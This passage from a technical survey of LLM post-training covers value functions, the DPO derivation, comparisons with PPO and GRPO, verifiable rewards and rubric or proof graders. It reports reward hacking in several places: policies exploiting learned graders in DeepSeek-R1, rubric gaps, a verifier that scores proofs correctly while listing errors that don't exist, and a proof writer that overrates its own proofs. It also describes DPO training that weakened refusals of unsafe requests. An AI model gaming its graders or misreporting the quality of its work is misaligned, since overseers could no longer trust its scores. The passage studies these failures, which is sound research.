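3. The value function, which has its own pretraining, receives two updates for each policy update. Its attention layers stay frozen, because their gradients had made it unstable.
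4. The advantage calculation skips text that the policy did not write, such as the output of a command, and connects the end of one action directly to the start of the next.

The table compares SAO with GRPO on a 30-billion-parameter model that could use Python to solve mathematics problems. Scores are percentages.

| Method | AIME 2025 | BeyondAIME | HMMT November 2025 | IMOAnswerBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
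| Standard GRPO | 84.2 | 54.8 | 76.0 | 55.8 |
| GRPO with SAO's filter | 93.5 | 70.8 | 84.0 | 70.0 |
| SAO | 97.3 | 74.8 | 88.3 | 74.0 |

Standard GRPO collapsed after about 160 steps, so the middle row is the fairer comparison. SAO led it by about four points on every test. On SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software problems, SAO scored 29.8 and GRPO with the filter scored 27.0. The methods performed about equally at first, and SAO pulled ahead after roughly 400 steps. Both used 128 rollouts per update. Wei and colleagues also found a value function useful on long tasks at that size. The results don't show whether the lead would hold with thousands of rollouts.

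Hou and colleagues also changed parts of SAO one at a time:

| Version | AIME 2025 | BeyondAIME |
|---|---|---|
| Full SAO | 97.3 | 74.8 |
| One value-function update per policy update | 95.0 | 69.8 |
| Attention layers not frozen | 90.6 | 74.5 |
| Average of a prompt's last eight rewards in place of the value function | 79.8 | 55.3 |

The last row shows that if a lab wants only one rollout per prompt, a trained value function is much better than a simple record of past rewards. The evidence for the other choices is weaker. Freezing the attention layers added 6.7 points on AIME but only 0.3 on BeyondAIME, while the second update helped more on BeyondAIME. AIME has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points, and Hou and colleagues report no repeated training runs.

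Single-rollout training also suits systems that learn from live users, who normally give feedback on one response rather than eight. In a simulation, Hou and colleagues changed the preferred writing style twice during training. After each change, SAO recovered faster than a method that used the average of the last 128 rewards as its baseline.

SAO's pretrained value function is not public, so Bai and colleagues at the retailer JD.com reproduced the method on a 4-billion-parameter model with only ten warm-up steps. After 100 steps, this version trailed GRPO by 9.9 points on single-turn mathematics and by 6.0 on mathematics with a Python interpreter. By step 500, it was 1.7 points behind on single-turn mathematics and 1.4 ahead with the interpreter.

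They then combined the two methods. Training began with eight responses per prompt, and the policy learned from group averages while the value function learned which responses in a group succeed. Once the value function ranked responses reliably, or after 150 steps at the latest, training switched permanently to one response per prompt. The combination ended with higher scores than GRPO on both tasks (67.0 to 63.6 and 64.6 to 61.8). Training can therefore use group averages until the value function is reliable, which avoids a separate pretraining stage.

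### Value functions that receive the answer

A value function can also predict better when it is given information that the policy lacks. Venkatraman and colleagues, at Mistral, studied this in August 2026. As with any baseline, the extra information must not depend on the token being evaluated. A reference answer qualifies because it exists before the policy starts writing. Other responses to the same prompt, and their rewards, also qualify. The response's own later tokens and the feedback on it do not qualify.

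The team compared group averages, an ordinary value function and an informed one, which received extra information, on a 4-billion-parameter model. They used no bootstrapping, so a value function could help only by reducing noise. The informed version earned the highest reward in every comparison. Its gain over the ordinary version was largest on Sudoku, where the policy filled in one cell per turn and the informed value function received the solved grid. Judging a half-filled grid without the solution means solving much of the puzzle, and the ordinary value function did worse than group averages. On a task about predicting the inputs and outputs of programs, the informed value function still earned the highest reward, although it received the three other responses in the group and their rewards instead of a reference answer.

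Wei and colleagues found much less benefit in mathematics. Giving the value function reference solutions raised its explained variance at the last token from 0.53 to 0.97, but accuracy on held-out problems changed by at most 0.9 points. Near the start of a response, the value function predicted almost as well without the solutions as with them, so most of the improvement may have come too late to affect important choices, whereas in Sudoku the solved grid helps to judge every move.

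Venkatraman and colleagues also tested a mixed baseline, which they call TETHER:

baseline = (1 − ρ) × average of the other responses + ρ × value function's prediction

If the other responses average 0.5, the value function predicts 0.8 and ρ is 0.4, the baseline is 0.62. Training starts with ρ = 0, which gives the leave-one-out average. After each batch, the method finds the mixture that would have best predicted that batch's rewards and moves ρ toward it for the next batch. Fitting ρ to a batch and using it on the same batch would make the baseline depend on the rewards it is subtracted from.

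TETHER beat the ordinary value function on all four tasks. Compared with group averages, it did better on a collection of reasoning puzzles and on formal proofs, equally well on the program task, and worse on Sudoku. Surprisingly, ρ settled highest on Sudoku, where the ordinary value function had performed worst. The team suspects that the value function eventually became accurate there, but that its poor early predictions had already harmed the policy's training.

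In a separate test on responses of up to 8,192 tokens, lowering λ from 1 to 0.999888 clearly improved both kinds of value function. At that setting, the final reward keeps 40 percent of its weight at the first token of the longest responses. Tests that compare only λ = 1 and λ = 0.95 would not show this improvement.

These experiments show that extra information can make a value function more useful, but they don't show whether it is worth its cost. The methods had equal numbers of rollouts, but the value functions used additional processors. The longest responses had about 32,000 tokens, much shorter than those in the tasks for which Z.ai made its change.

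### The case for staying with group averages

Large developers such as DeepSeek and the team behind K2-Horizon still train without a value function. One possible reason is the ties at large batch sizes, since a lab that already generates thousands of rollouts per update may gain nothing from the extra model. But neither has shown that it compared GRPO with a well-built value function on its own tasks.

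If the policy succeeds half the time, the typical error of a leave-one-out average is 0.19 with a group of eight responses and 0.13 with a group of sixteen. Doubling the group size therefore removes about a third of the error, but halves the number of different prompts in a batch of fixed size.

The Tencent team gives the most direct report of GRPO failing on very long tasks, but it reports benchmark scores for GRPO only through step 20. The agent solved 49.4 percent of the tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1 before reinforcement learning and 51.7 percent after both 10 and 20 steps of GRPO. With PPO, it reached 64.0 percent, but over about 110 steps. GRPO's reward showed no upward trend, which Yang and colleagues attribute partly to groups in which every attempt fails.

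Their PPO run also had a speed advantage. Because it made only one attempt per task, the team could launch 560 attempts, train on the first 512 to finish and cancel the rest. Doing this under GRPO would break up groups of attempts at the same task. But the slowest attempts tend to be at the hardest tasks, so canceling them removes some of the long attempts where a value function is supposed to help most.

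## Training on preferences without a reward model

GRPO removed the value function but still needed a score for every response. DPO trains directly on preference pairs, so it needs no value function, scores or new responses during training. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) derived DPO's loss from the same objective that PPO maximizes in RLHF, which means that in theory these simplifications should not make the results worse. However, DPO has usually performed worse than methods that sample new responses, and researchers disagree about why.

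### Deriving the loss

RLHF maximizes the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model. For any reward function r, the policy that does this best has a known form:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Here x is the prompt, y is a complete response, and Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. The reason becomes clear when one rewrites the objective for a single prompt:

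expected reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref) = β log Z(x) − β × KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term on the right doesn't depend on the policy. The KL divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so no other policy can do better than π*.

Suppose that β is 1 and only two responses, A and B, are possible. The reference model gives A a probability of 0.2 and B a probability of 0.8, and the reward is 1 for A and 0 for B. The formula multiplies 0.2 by e, which gives 0.54, and leaves B at 0.8. Dividing both by their sum, 1.34, gives 0.40 for A and 0.60 for B. The optimal policy produces A twice as often as the reference model does but still produces B more often, because the KL penalty keeps it near the reference.

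Nobody can use this formula directly on a language model, since Z(x) is a sum over every possible response. Rafailov and colleagues solved it for the reward instead, which gives the log-ratio formula already described, with its constant written out:

r(x, y) = β log[ π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ] + β log Z(x)

In the example, the log ratios are +0.70 for A and −0.30 for B. They differ by 1, which is exactly the difference in reward. The Bradley-Terry model uses only this difference, so the Z(x) term cancels:

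P(A preferred to B) = σ( β × log ratio of A − β × log ratio of B )

The last step puts the policy in training, π, in place of the unknown optimum and fits it to people's choices, just as one would fit a reward model:

loss = −log σ( β log[ π(preferred) / π_ref(preferred) ] − β log[ π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected) ] )

Each update raises the log probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one. The update is weighted by the probability, under the policy's implied rewards, that the rejected response is better. This weight is 0.5 at the start of training, when both log ratios are zero. It falls to 0.12 when the preferred response's implied reward is 2 points higher than the rejected one's, and rises to 0.88 when it is 2 points lower. Rafailov and colleagues found that training without the weight could cause the model to degenerate.

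### When DPO matches the two-stage method

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, proved that DPO and the two-stage method (a reward model, then reinforcement learning) reach the same policy under these conditions:

- Both methods fit the same preference pairs with the Bradley-Terry formula and use the same reference model.
- The reward model can represent exactly the same reward functions as the policy's log ratios.
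- The policy network can represent the optimal policy.
- Both methods find the exact optimum.

Real training meets none of the last three conditions perfectly. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) points out that the formula for π* assumes a choice among all possible policies, but training can reach only those the network can represent.

The dataset also covers only a tiny share of possible responses. Xu and colleagues constructed an example with three possible responses. The reference model gives the first two a probability of 0.5 each and never generates the third. The dataset contains one pair, in which the first response is preferred to the second. Any policy that never generates the second response minimizes DPO's loss, even if it generates the third 90 percent of the time. RLHF rules this policy out because the KL penalty is infinite for a response that the reference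 model never generates.

Language models give every response a nonzero probability, so the difference is less stark in practice. In a toy experiment with eight prompts and eight responses, DPO raised the probability of one response outside the dataset from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model overrated such responses too, but PPO applies the KL penalty to whatever responses it samples from the policy. DPO computes log ratios only for responses in the dataset, so its loss doesn't directly restrain the others.

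### Falling probability of preferred responses

DPO's loss depends only on the gap between the two log ratios. Suppose β is 0.1 and training has moved the preferred response's log ratio to +2 and the rejected one's to −3. The margin is 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, and the loss is 0.474, down from 0.693 at the start. Log ratios of −4 and −9 give the same margin, the same loss and the same weight in the next update. But in this second case the policy generates the preferred response about 55 times less often than the reference model does, and the lost probability has gone to responses that nobody compared.

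Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, tracked how likely the policy was to produce the dataset's preferred responses during training with IPO, a close relative of DPO that aims for a fixed margin. These responses became less likely in every experiment, and the drop was largest when the policy trained on a fixed dataset. The policies still improved on their starting point, so the decline is not harmful in itself. A dataset's preferred response is only the better of two, and a good policy may find something better than both.

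The outcome depends on which responses gain probability. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) describes models that became less likely to refuse unsafe requests after researchers trained them to refuse. Suppose a model answers a dangerous request with one of two refusals, each with a probability of 0.4, and complies the rest of the time. A labeler prefers the first refusal. If training reduces the probability of the first refusal to 0.2 and the second to 0.002, the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.489 at β = 0.1, but the model complies 80 percent of the time instead of 20.

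The failure happens mainly when the two responses in a pair are similar, because lowering the probability of the rejected response then tends to lower the probability of the preferred one too. *Unintentional Unalignment* introduces a score that measures this similarity in the model's internal representations. Removing the pairs with high scores prevented the loss of refusals, so better data can at least partly fix the problem without a reward model.

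### Early comparisons with PPO

DPO did better than PPO in the first tests. Rafailov and colleagues trained models to summarize Reddit posts, and GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones about 61 percent of the time, compared with 57 percent for PPO's. On news articles, which neither method had used in training, the figures were 36 and 26 percent. When people compared the two methods' summaries directly, they chose DPO's 58 percent of the time.

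However, the largest models had only 6 billion parameters, and the dialogue test had no working PPO model. The team tried a public one but could not get it to outperform Pythia-2.8B, the pretrained model they had used for DPO. As a stand-in for PPO, they sampled 128 responses and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. DPO did about as well.

Xu and colleagues tuned PPO more carefully in 2024. On dialogue with a 7-billion-parameter model, GPT-4 preferred PPO's response in 42 percent of comparisons and DPO's in 30 percent, with the rest tied. The gap was far larger in competitive programming. The table gives the percentage of problems that a 34-billion-parameter model solved. The model had five attempts per problem on APPS and ten submissions per problem, chosen from 1,000 programs, on CodeContests.

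| Method | APPS, introductory | CodeContests |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 38.6 | 15.2 |
| DPO on a fixed dataset | Not tested | 0.0 |
| DPO on the model's own programs | 34.2 | 3.2 |
| PPO | 44.4 | 22.4 |

After one pass over the CodeContests pairs, the DPO model generated meaningless fragments of code. But the DPO and PPO runs cannot show what a learned reward model contributes, because automatic tests supplied both PPO's rewards and the labels for DPO's pairs.

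The comparison between PPO and DPO also depends heavily on tuning. With its initial settings and a batch size of 64, PPO solved only 18.0 percent of the introductory problems, well behind DPO trained on the model's own programs. Normalizing advantages, using larger batches and slowly updating the reference model raised PPO's score to 44.4 percent.

On general chat data, PPO's lead over DPO was small. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a 13-billion-parameter Tülu 2 model on five preference datasets, using each dataset both to train a policy with DPO and to train a reward model for PPO. PPO had the higher average over 11 benchmarks every time, by 0.1 to 1.2 points, with a mean lead of 0.7. It scored 2.9 points higher than DPO in coding and 2.3 higher in safety, but 2.5 lower in truthfulness.

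The choice of data mattered far more. Across 14 datasets, DPO's average score ranged from 51.5 to 61.0. Making PPO's reward model five times larger raised the average only from 62.2 to 62.8, mostly through better results on school mathematics. On this evidence, a lab with a limited budget could reasonably have chosen DPO and spent the savings on better preference data.

These comparisons don't show why PPO outperformed DPO. DPO uses a different loss from PPO, trains on a fixed dataset instead of fresh samples, and has no separate model to score responses. Later experiments varied these factors one or two at a time.

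### Does the loss explain the gap?

The loss seems to matter least. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B with DPO and GRPO, using the same scorer for both. For mathematics, the scorer was a program that checks the final answer, and for general instructions, it was an open reward model. Every DPO run learned from pairs of the model's own responses, with the better-scoring response marked as preferred. The runs differed in how often the team replaced the model that wrote the responses with the current policy.

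The table gives accuracy on mathematics problems and scores on two instruction-following tests, with GPT-4 as the judge.

| Method | Source of responses | MATH-500 | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | – | 47.4 | 27.3 | 32.0 |
| Offline DPO | Starting model | 53.7 | 53.2 | 39.4 |
| Semi-online DPO | Updated every 10 steps | 57.2 | 81.6 | 61.1 |
| Online DPO | Current policy | 58.7 | 83.1 | 62.8 |
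| GRPO | Current policy | 58.1 | 75.2 | 59.1 |

Neither loss was clearly better in the last two rows, where online DPO and GRPO used the same scorer and equally fresh responses. Their mathematics scores were within the margin of error. Online DPO led on the instruction tests, but when GPT-4o replaced the original judge on Arena-Hard, GRPO led by 54.3 to 50.4.

Changes to DPO's loss have also produced little improvement. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* compared DPO with 19 variants on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, training each five times on school mathematics. After correction for the number of comparisons, none was significantly better than the original. One, SimPO, was significantly worse at this size, by 11.5 points.

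In the same study, a version of GRPO beat DPO by 8.9 points on the school mathematics test (58.0 to 49.1). But on a harder mathematics test, five methods, including these two, scored within 0.54 points of one another. The study did not test GRPO on its 7-billion-parameter model, so the lead may not hold in larger models.

### The effect of a fixed dataset

Fresh samples made a much larger difference. In Lanchantin and colleagues' experiment, offline and online DPO used the same loss and scorer, but online DPO scored 5 points higher on mathematics and 30 points higher on AlpacaEval. Some of the 30 points may come from features that both the reward model and the GPT-4 judge score highly, since online training can push responses further toward those features. The mathematics result does not have this problem. Online DPO scored 58.9 percent on MATH-500 when the model generating the responses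 was updated only every 100 steps, as good as when it was updated at every step.

Tang and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, tested why fresh samples help. They trained an 11-billion-parameter preference model to stand in for human judgment and used it to relabel four public datasets. Offline training used these labels directly. For online training, they trained a smaller preference model on the same labels, then used it to label pairs of responses that the policy had just generated. Both methods used the IPO loss. At the same distance from the starting policy, online training generally produced better responses, and its best result was higher on all four datasets.

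To test whether online training helps because it exposes the policy to a wider range of responses, the team saved every pair from an online run and trained a new policy on the same pairs in random order. Training on them in the original order would have reproduced the online run. The shuffled pairs gave little improvement over the ordinary fixed dataset, except on conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. The responses and labels were identical, so most of the benefit came from learning about responses when the policy was likely to write them. A small amount of shuffling did no harm, which fits Lanchantin and colleagues' result for occasional updates.

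Training offline on better responses did not solve the problem. When both responses in each pair came from a fully trained online policy, offline training barely improved on the starting model. It did better when at least one response came from the starting model. A weak policy learns little from a comparison between two excellent responses if it would almost never write either of them.

The team then tried a loss that only imitates the preferred response. Online training still performed best on most datasets, but the shuffled data now worked about as well as the online run. Stale pairs may therefore do the most harm with losses like DPO's, which also lower the probability of rejected responses. If so, the loss and the fixed dataset are not fully separate causes.

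The gap narrowed only slowly as policies grew to 11 billion parameters. These were older models and small by current standards, so the experiments cannot show whether the gap would close at the sizes labs now train.

### Whether a separate scorer adds anything

A reward model trained on the same preference pairs adds no information to them. Sampling from the policy adds none either, since no human judges the new responses. Swamy and colleagues therefore asked why the two-stage method should help.

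One study compared offline and online DPO by training Pythia models to summarize Reddit posts, using the same DPO loss and settings for both. In the online version, the policy wrote 25 summaries per post, a reward model ranked them, and the best and worst became a new preference pair. The reward model started from the same checkpoint and learned from the same human choices as offline DPO, yet the online version's win rate was 10 to 12 percentage points higher. The lead stayed about the same with smaller datasets. Online DPO could also improve a policy that had already finished offline DPO.

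This comparison changes both the samples and the scorer, but a further test partly separates their effects. The team built a dataset entirely from the starting policy's own summaries, with GPT-4o choosing the winners. One round of online DPO from that policy did no better than offline DPO, because it only replaced GPT-4o's labels with the reward model's labels on the same kind of summaries. Online DPO did help when it started from the policy that offline DPO had already improved and used that policy's summaries. The scorer was useful because it could judge responses that the original dataset did not contain.

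A policy trained with DPO can also score responses through its log ratios, but less accurately than an ordinary reward model. On held-out pairs, accuracy fell when the score had to be a sum of token probabilities, and fell again when it also had to be relative to a reference model. More accurate scorers were also better at picking the best of many summaries. Tang and colleagues likewise found that a preference model classified pairs more accurately than a policy of the same size.

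Swamy and colleagues explain this by the difference between judging and writing. If it takes less data to learn what makes a good summary than to learn how to write one, a lab can first learn a simple scorer and then search only for policies that do well by it. DPO has to learn the harder task directly. Their explanation predicts that the lead should disappear when judging is as hard as writing, and they tested this in two ways:

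1. They limited summaries to two words. Online DPO then improved on offline DPO by about 1 point at most.
2. They scored summaries by word overlap with a particular human-written summary, which a scorer can know only by memorizing that summary. Online DPO gave no improvement.

The result for two-word summaries also fits the argument about fresh samples, since a dataset can cover short responses much more fully. The word-overlap test is better evidence for Swamy and colleagues' explanation because it did not shorten the summaries. But it used an unusual measure of quality, and the reward model may have been too poor to help. Together, the experiments suggest that fresh samples and a scorer are parts of one mechanism, in which the policy writes something new and the scorer rates it based on people's earlier judgments.

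### Online and iterative DPO

Online DPO restores both while keeping DPO's loss. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the steps:

1. The current policy writes several responses to each prompt.
2. A reward model scores them.
3. The highest-scoring response becomes the preferred one and the lowest-scoring becomes the rejected one.
4. DPO's loss updates the policy on these pairs.
5. The process repeats with new responses from the updated policy.

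Iterative DPO does the same in a few large rounds. Both methods restore the sampling and reward model that DPO removed, but they don't need a value function or the other components PPO uses to estimate advantages.

Xu and colleagues tested iterative DPO on a dataset about safety and helpfulness. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on the existing pairs gave safe responses 71.8 percent of the time. One round of training on its own responses, labeled by a reward model, raised this to 86.7 percent, and a second round raised it to 99.7 percent, about equal to PPO. But the model was still less helpful than one trained with PPO from the same starting model, scoring −2.96 on helpfulness after four rounds, compared with 4.47 for PPO.

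The review *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) places online preference methods between offline DPO and full reinforcement learning, and notes that they can only work with what the policy already produces. Xu and colleagues ran into this limit in programming, where the model often wrote no correct program for a problem. In those cases they used a solution from the dataset as the preferred response, which made the pair partly off-policy again and may have contributed to the poor results.

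### Reward models that choose the pairs

Developers can also reintroduce a scorer without online training, by using it to prepare the fixed dataset. In the best-known case, Llama 3, Meta used a reward model to select training data and then trained with DPO. *OffSeeker* (2026) applies the idea to an agent that carries out research tasks. A supervised model made several attempts at each task, and a stronger language model scored them for logic, accuracy and overall quality. The developers paired each of the two best attempts with each of the two worst, which gave four pairs per task. After removing pairs without a clear winner, they had about 21,000 pairs for DPO.

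*Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) proposes replacing each yes-or-no label with a probability from a preference model. With an ordinary label, DPO's loss keeps falling as the margin grows, so training can always reduce the loss by making the rejected response less likely. With a label of 0.7, the usual cross-entropy loss is lowest at a margin of 0.85, or a gap of 8.5 between the log ratios at β = 0.1. Above that margin, training narrows the gap. The preference model adds information about how close a comparison was, which a single human choice doesn't record.

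These methods fit the explanation that the removed component's function moved elsewhere in the pipeline. The reward model no longer takes part in each policy update, but it is still used to select the responses the policy learns from. The term "reward-free" is therefore accurate for the loss but not for the whole pipeline.

### Why developers still use DPO

DPO needs much less memory and compute than PPO. By the byte counts used earlier, PPO's four 7-billion-parameter models need about 252 gigabytes, excluding working memory. DPO needs 126 because it uses only two models, the policy in training and a frozen reference model. Since DPO's dataset is fixed, a lab can compute the reference model's probabilities once and then remove that model from memory, which leaves 112. DPO also avoids generating responses during training, which is slow. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, a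 run with the 1.5-billion-parameter model took 0.33 GPU-hours with DPO and 2.8 with online reinforcement learning.

Online DPO gives up much of this saving because it must generate and score responses again. Semi-online DPO keeps more of it because a lab can generate a large batch of responses in parallel without sending new weights to the generating machines after every step.

Stability is the other usual argument. *BiasGRPO* (2026) repeats the common view that a fixed dataset makes DPO less prone to unstable training and to exploiting errors in a reward model. In Tang and colleagues' experiments, however, policies trained offline also improved at first and then got worse as they moved further from their starting point. Removing the reward model did not prevent over-optimization, because a policy can also overfit a limited set of preferences.

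Some recent developers have found DPO better than GRPO for their own tasks. *Self-Guided Plan Extraction for Instruction-Following Tasks with Goal-Conditional Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared the two for training a planner that guides another agent. The success rate was 0.21 with DPO and 0.18 with GRPO. The developers suggest that their task was essentially to choose between plans, which suits DPO's loss on pairs. *StatLLaMA* (2026), about a small model specialized in statistics, describes switching from GRPO to DPO, which improved the model's general reasoning while preserving its specialized skills. Each result comes from a single project, and the planner's gain was small.

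Larger developers have also kept DPO, but the recipes for Olmo 3 and Llama 4 both combine it with online reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues had proposed it as a way to train on preferences without reinforcement learning.

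## Replacing learned graders with automatic checks

Another way to avoid a learned reward model is to keep reinforcement learning but use verifiable rewards, which come from automatic checks. These rewards require no human comparisons or second network, and a confident tone in an answer does not affect them.

### The rules in DeepSeek-R1

The best-known example is DeepSeek's R1-Zero. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe a reward with two equally weighted parts:

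reward = accuracy + format

In mathematics, the model had to write its final answer in a box, and a program compared it with the reference answer. In competitive programming, a compiler ran the model's code on test cases. Responses earned the format reward by putting their reasoning between the required markers. Over 10,400 training steps, accuracy on the 2024 AIME problems rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent.

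DeepSeek said it did not use neural reward models in this training because it had observed policies exploiting them during large-scale reinforcement learning, and because retraining them takes a lot of compute and complicates the pipeline.

The checks also took work to build. Programming contest sites do not publish their original test cases, so for about 7,700 problems DeepSeek had an older language model write programs that generate tests. DeepSeek then discarded tests that correct solutions failed and kept those that exposed errors in incorrect solutions. A learned model helped build the check, but DeepSeek could filter out the model's mistakes before using the tests.

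DeepSeek also tried *process reward models*, the kind of stepwise grader that Meta had used to filter training data for Llama 3. Guo and colleagues list three problems with using them in reinforcement learning:

1. It is hard to define what counts as a single step in general reasoning.
2. It is hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct. Labels from models may be unsatisfactory, and labeling by hand doesn't scale.
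3. Policies learn to exploit a step grader too, so it needs retraining.

The DeepSeek-R1 paper tested process reward models, which score intermediate reasoning steps. They were good at ranking finished responses and guiding a search, but their benefits were too small to justify the extra computation in large-scale reinforcement learning. The paper describes this as a failed attempt but doesn't rule out the approach.

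### The reward models that R1 kept

No simple program can tell whether an essay is helpful. For R1 itself, DeepSeek therefore trained two conventional reward models:

- The helpfulness model learned from 66,000 pairs of responses. DeepSeek-V3 judged each pair four times, with the order randomized, and DeepSeek kept only the pairs with a clear winner. The model scored only the final summary, so that it would interfere less with the reasoning.
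- The safety model learned from responses to 106,000 prompts, each labeled safe or unsafe. It scored the reasoning as well as the summary.

DeepSeek used learned graders only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final reinforcement learning stage, because the policy could learn to exploit them with longer use. Guo and colleagues show a training run in which the helpfulness reward kept rising while performance on programming problems fell.

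During the final stage, R1's score rose from 62.1 to 87.6 on AlpacaEval and from 75.6 to 92.3 on Arena-Hard, but only from 78.1 to 79.8 on AIME. The stage also included reasoning tasks with rule-based rewards, so these results don't isolate the effect of the reward models. The helpfulness reward model was trained on pairs that DeepSeek-V3 judged using a prompt in Arena-Hard's format, so it probably learned a standard close to that benchmark's.

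DeepSeek used a third type of grader to select some of R1's supervised data. It showed DeepSeek-V3 a reference answer and asked whether the model's answer was correct. Guo and colleagues found this method hard to exploit when answers were short, but say it generalizes poorly to long or open-ended writing. Thus, DeepSeek removed learned reward models only from reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

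### Generative graders and rubrics

The learned grader later returned as a generative reward model, which writes out an assessment before giving a score. DeepSeek had used one before R1. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), V3 judged its own responses to open-ended questions and combined several votes. On RewardBench, which tests whether a grader can identify the better response, a single V3 judgment scored 87.0 and a majority vote of six judgments scored 89.6.

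*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes a generative reward model that grades general tasks using a separate rubric, or list of criteria, for each prompt. DeepSeek mostly kept rule-based rewards for reasoning and agent tasks. For search agents, it combined questions with verified answers and broader requests that the generative model graded by rubric.

*DR Tulu* (2025), about a model that researches questions and writes long answers with citations, argues that concrete criteria reduce the effect of a grader's biases and make its scores more consistent. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) gives a typical formula. A language model scores a report from 0 to 4 on each criterion, and a program divides each score by 4 and takes a weighted average:

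rubric reward = Σₖ wₖsₖ / Σₖ wₖ

Here sₖ is the rescaled score on criterion k and wₖ is its importance. Suppose three criteria have weights of 3, 2 and 1, and a report scores 4, 2 and 0 on them. The rubric reward is (3 × 1 + 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 0) / 6, or 0.67. The rubric reward makes up half of the total reward, format and citation quality 20 percent each, and use of the search tool 10 percent. With full marks for format and search and half marks for citations, the report's total reward is 0.73. A report that met none of the content criteria could in principle earn up to 0.5.

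Most of the measured gains are for complete training stages. In *RubricEM* (2026), reinforcement learning with rubric rewards raised an 8-billion-parameter model's average on four long-form benchmarks from 49.2 to 55.5. This shows that the training helped, but not that a rubric works better than a conventional reward model.

Rubrics have also spread to tasks that have automatic tests. *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2026) used a rubric-based grader to select software agents' attempts for further fine-tuning, because test results alone were too limited. The selected data encouraged better working habits and improved results on held-out tasks. The grader had to be good at verifying work but did not need to be an expert programmer. The paper left using the grader as a reward in reinforcement learning to future research.

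*DeepSeek-V4* attributes robust scoring and superior performance to using the policy as its own grader, but does not quantify the improvement. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) finds rubric-like criteria in the reports on Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4, but notes that such practices are often only partly documented. The evidence that these labs adopted rubrics is therefore stronger than the evidence that rubrics helped.

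Z.ai kept conventional reward models in early 2026. *GLM-5* describes a combination of three graders for general tasks, each with a different weakness:

| Grader | Strength | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | Precise and easy to interpret | Cover only what a fixed rule can express |
| Conventional reward model | Little noise and efficient training | Policies can exploit superficial patterns |
| Generative reward model | Harder to exploit | Noisier scores |

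Rewards that are harder to exploit can still be exploited. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) warns that policies may take advantage of important gaps in a rubric or a grader's mistakes, so a higher rubric score does not always mean a better response.

### A proof grader and its checker

Learned graders also returned in mathematics, where automatic checks had worked best. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) identifies two limits of checking final answers. A model can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning, and many problems ask for a proof, which has no final answer to compare. Models trained on final answers still often wrote invalid proofs and judged flawed proofs to be correct.

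DeepSeek trained a *verifier*, a generative reward model for proofs. It reads a problem and a proof, lists any errors and gives one of three scores: 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for a sound proof with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for a fatally flawed one. DeepSeek collected 17,503 contest problems, generated proofs with an earlier model and had mathematicians score a sample. It then trained the verifier by reinforcement learning to match their scores:

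verifier reward = format × (1 − |predicted score − expert score|)

This reward gives the verifier full credit for correctly scoring a proof 0.5 even when the errors it lists don't exist. DeepSeek therefore used experts' ratings of the verifier's analyses to train a *meta-verifier*, which checks whether the listed errors are real and justify the score. DeepSeek then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating, so a correct score with invented errors could earn nothing.

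With the meta-verifier added, the average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96 on held-out data, while the verifier's scores stayed as accurate as before. This is the clearest measurement of what the meta-verifier contributed. However, the meta-verifier itself rated the analyses, so part of the gain may reflect its own biases. Expert ratings of the same analyses would be stronger evidence.

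The verifier then supplied the reward for a proof-writing model. That model wrote a proof and an assessment of it, and DeepSeek combined the two rewards:

reward = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × assessment reward

The assessment reward is high when the model's score for its own proof matches the verifier's and the meta-verifier approves of the analysis. Assuming perfect format and an approved analysis in each case, the rewards are:

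| Verifier's score for the proof | Model's score for its own proof | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

Training rewards the proof writer more for admitting a fatal error than for denying it, and rewards fixing the error far more than either. Before this training, the proof writer tended to call its own proofs correct even when the verifier easily found flaws.

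The finished model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a university competition in which the best human score was 90. To get these results, DeepSeek started with a pool of 64 proofs for each problem, analyzed each proof 64 times and revised the best ones for up to 16 rounds. The results therefore reflect both the learned grader used in training and heavy verification afterward, and they don't show how much each contributed.

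The verifier avoids one of R1's objections to process reward models, because it can identify an error anywhere in a proof without anyone first dividing the proof into steps. DeepSeek dealt with exploitation by checking the verifier's analyses and repeatedly retraining it on new proofs, so it took on the retraining it had avoided with R1. DeepSeek also used the dataset and reward method to train Speciale, an experimental version of V3.2.

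### How models exploit automatic tests

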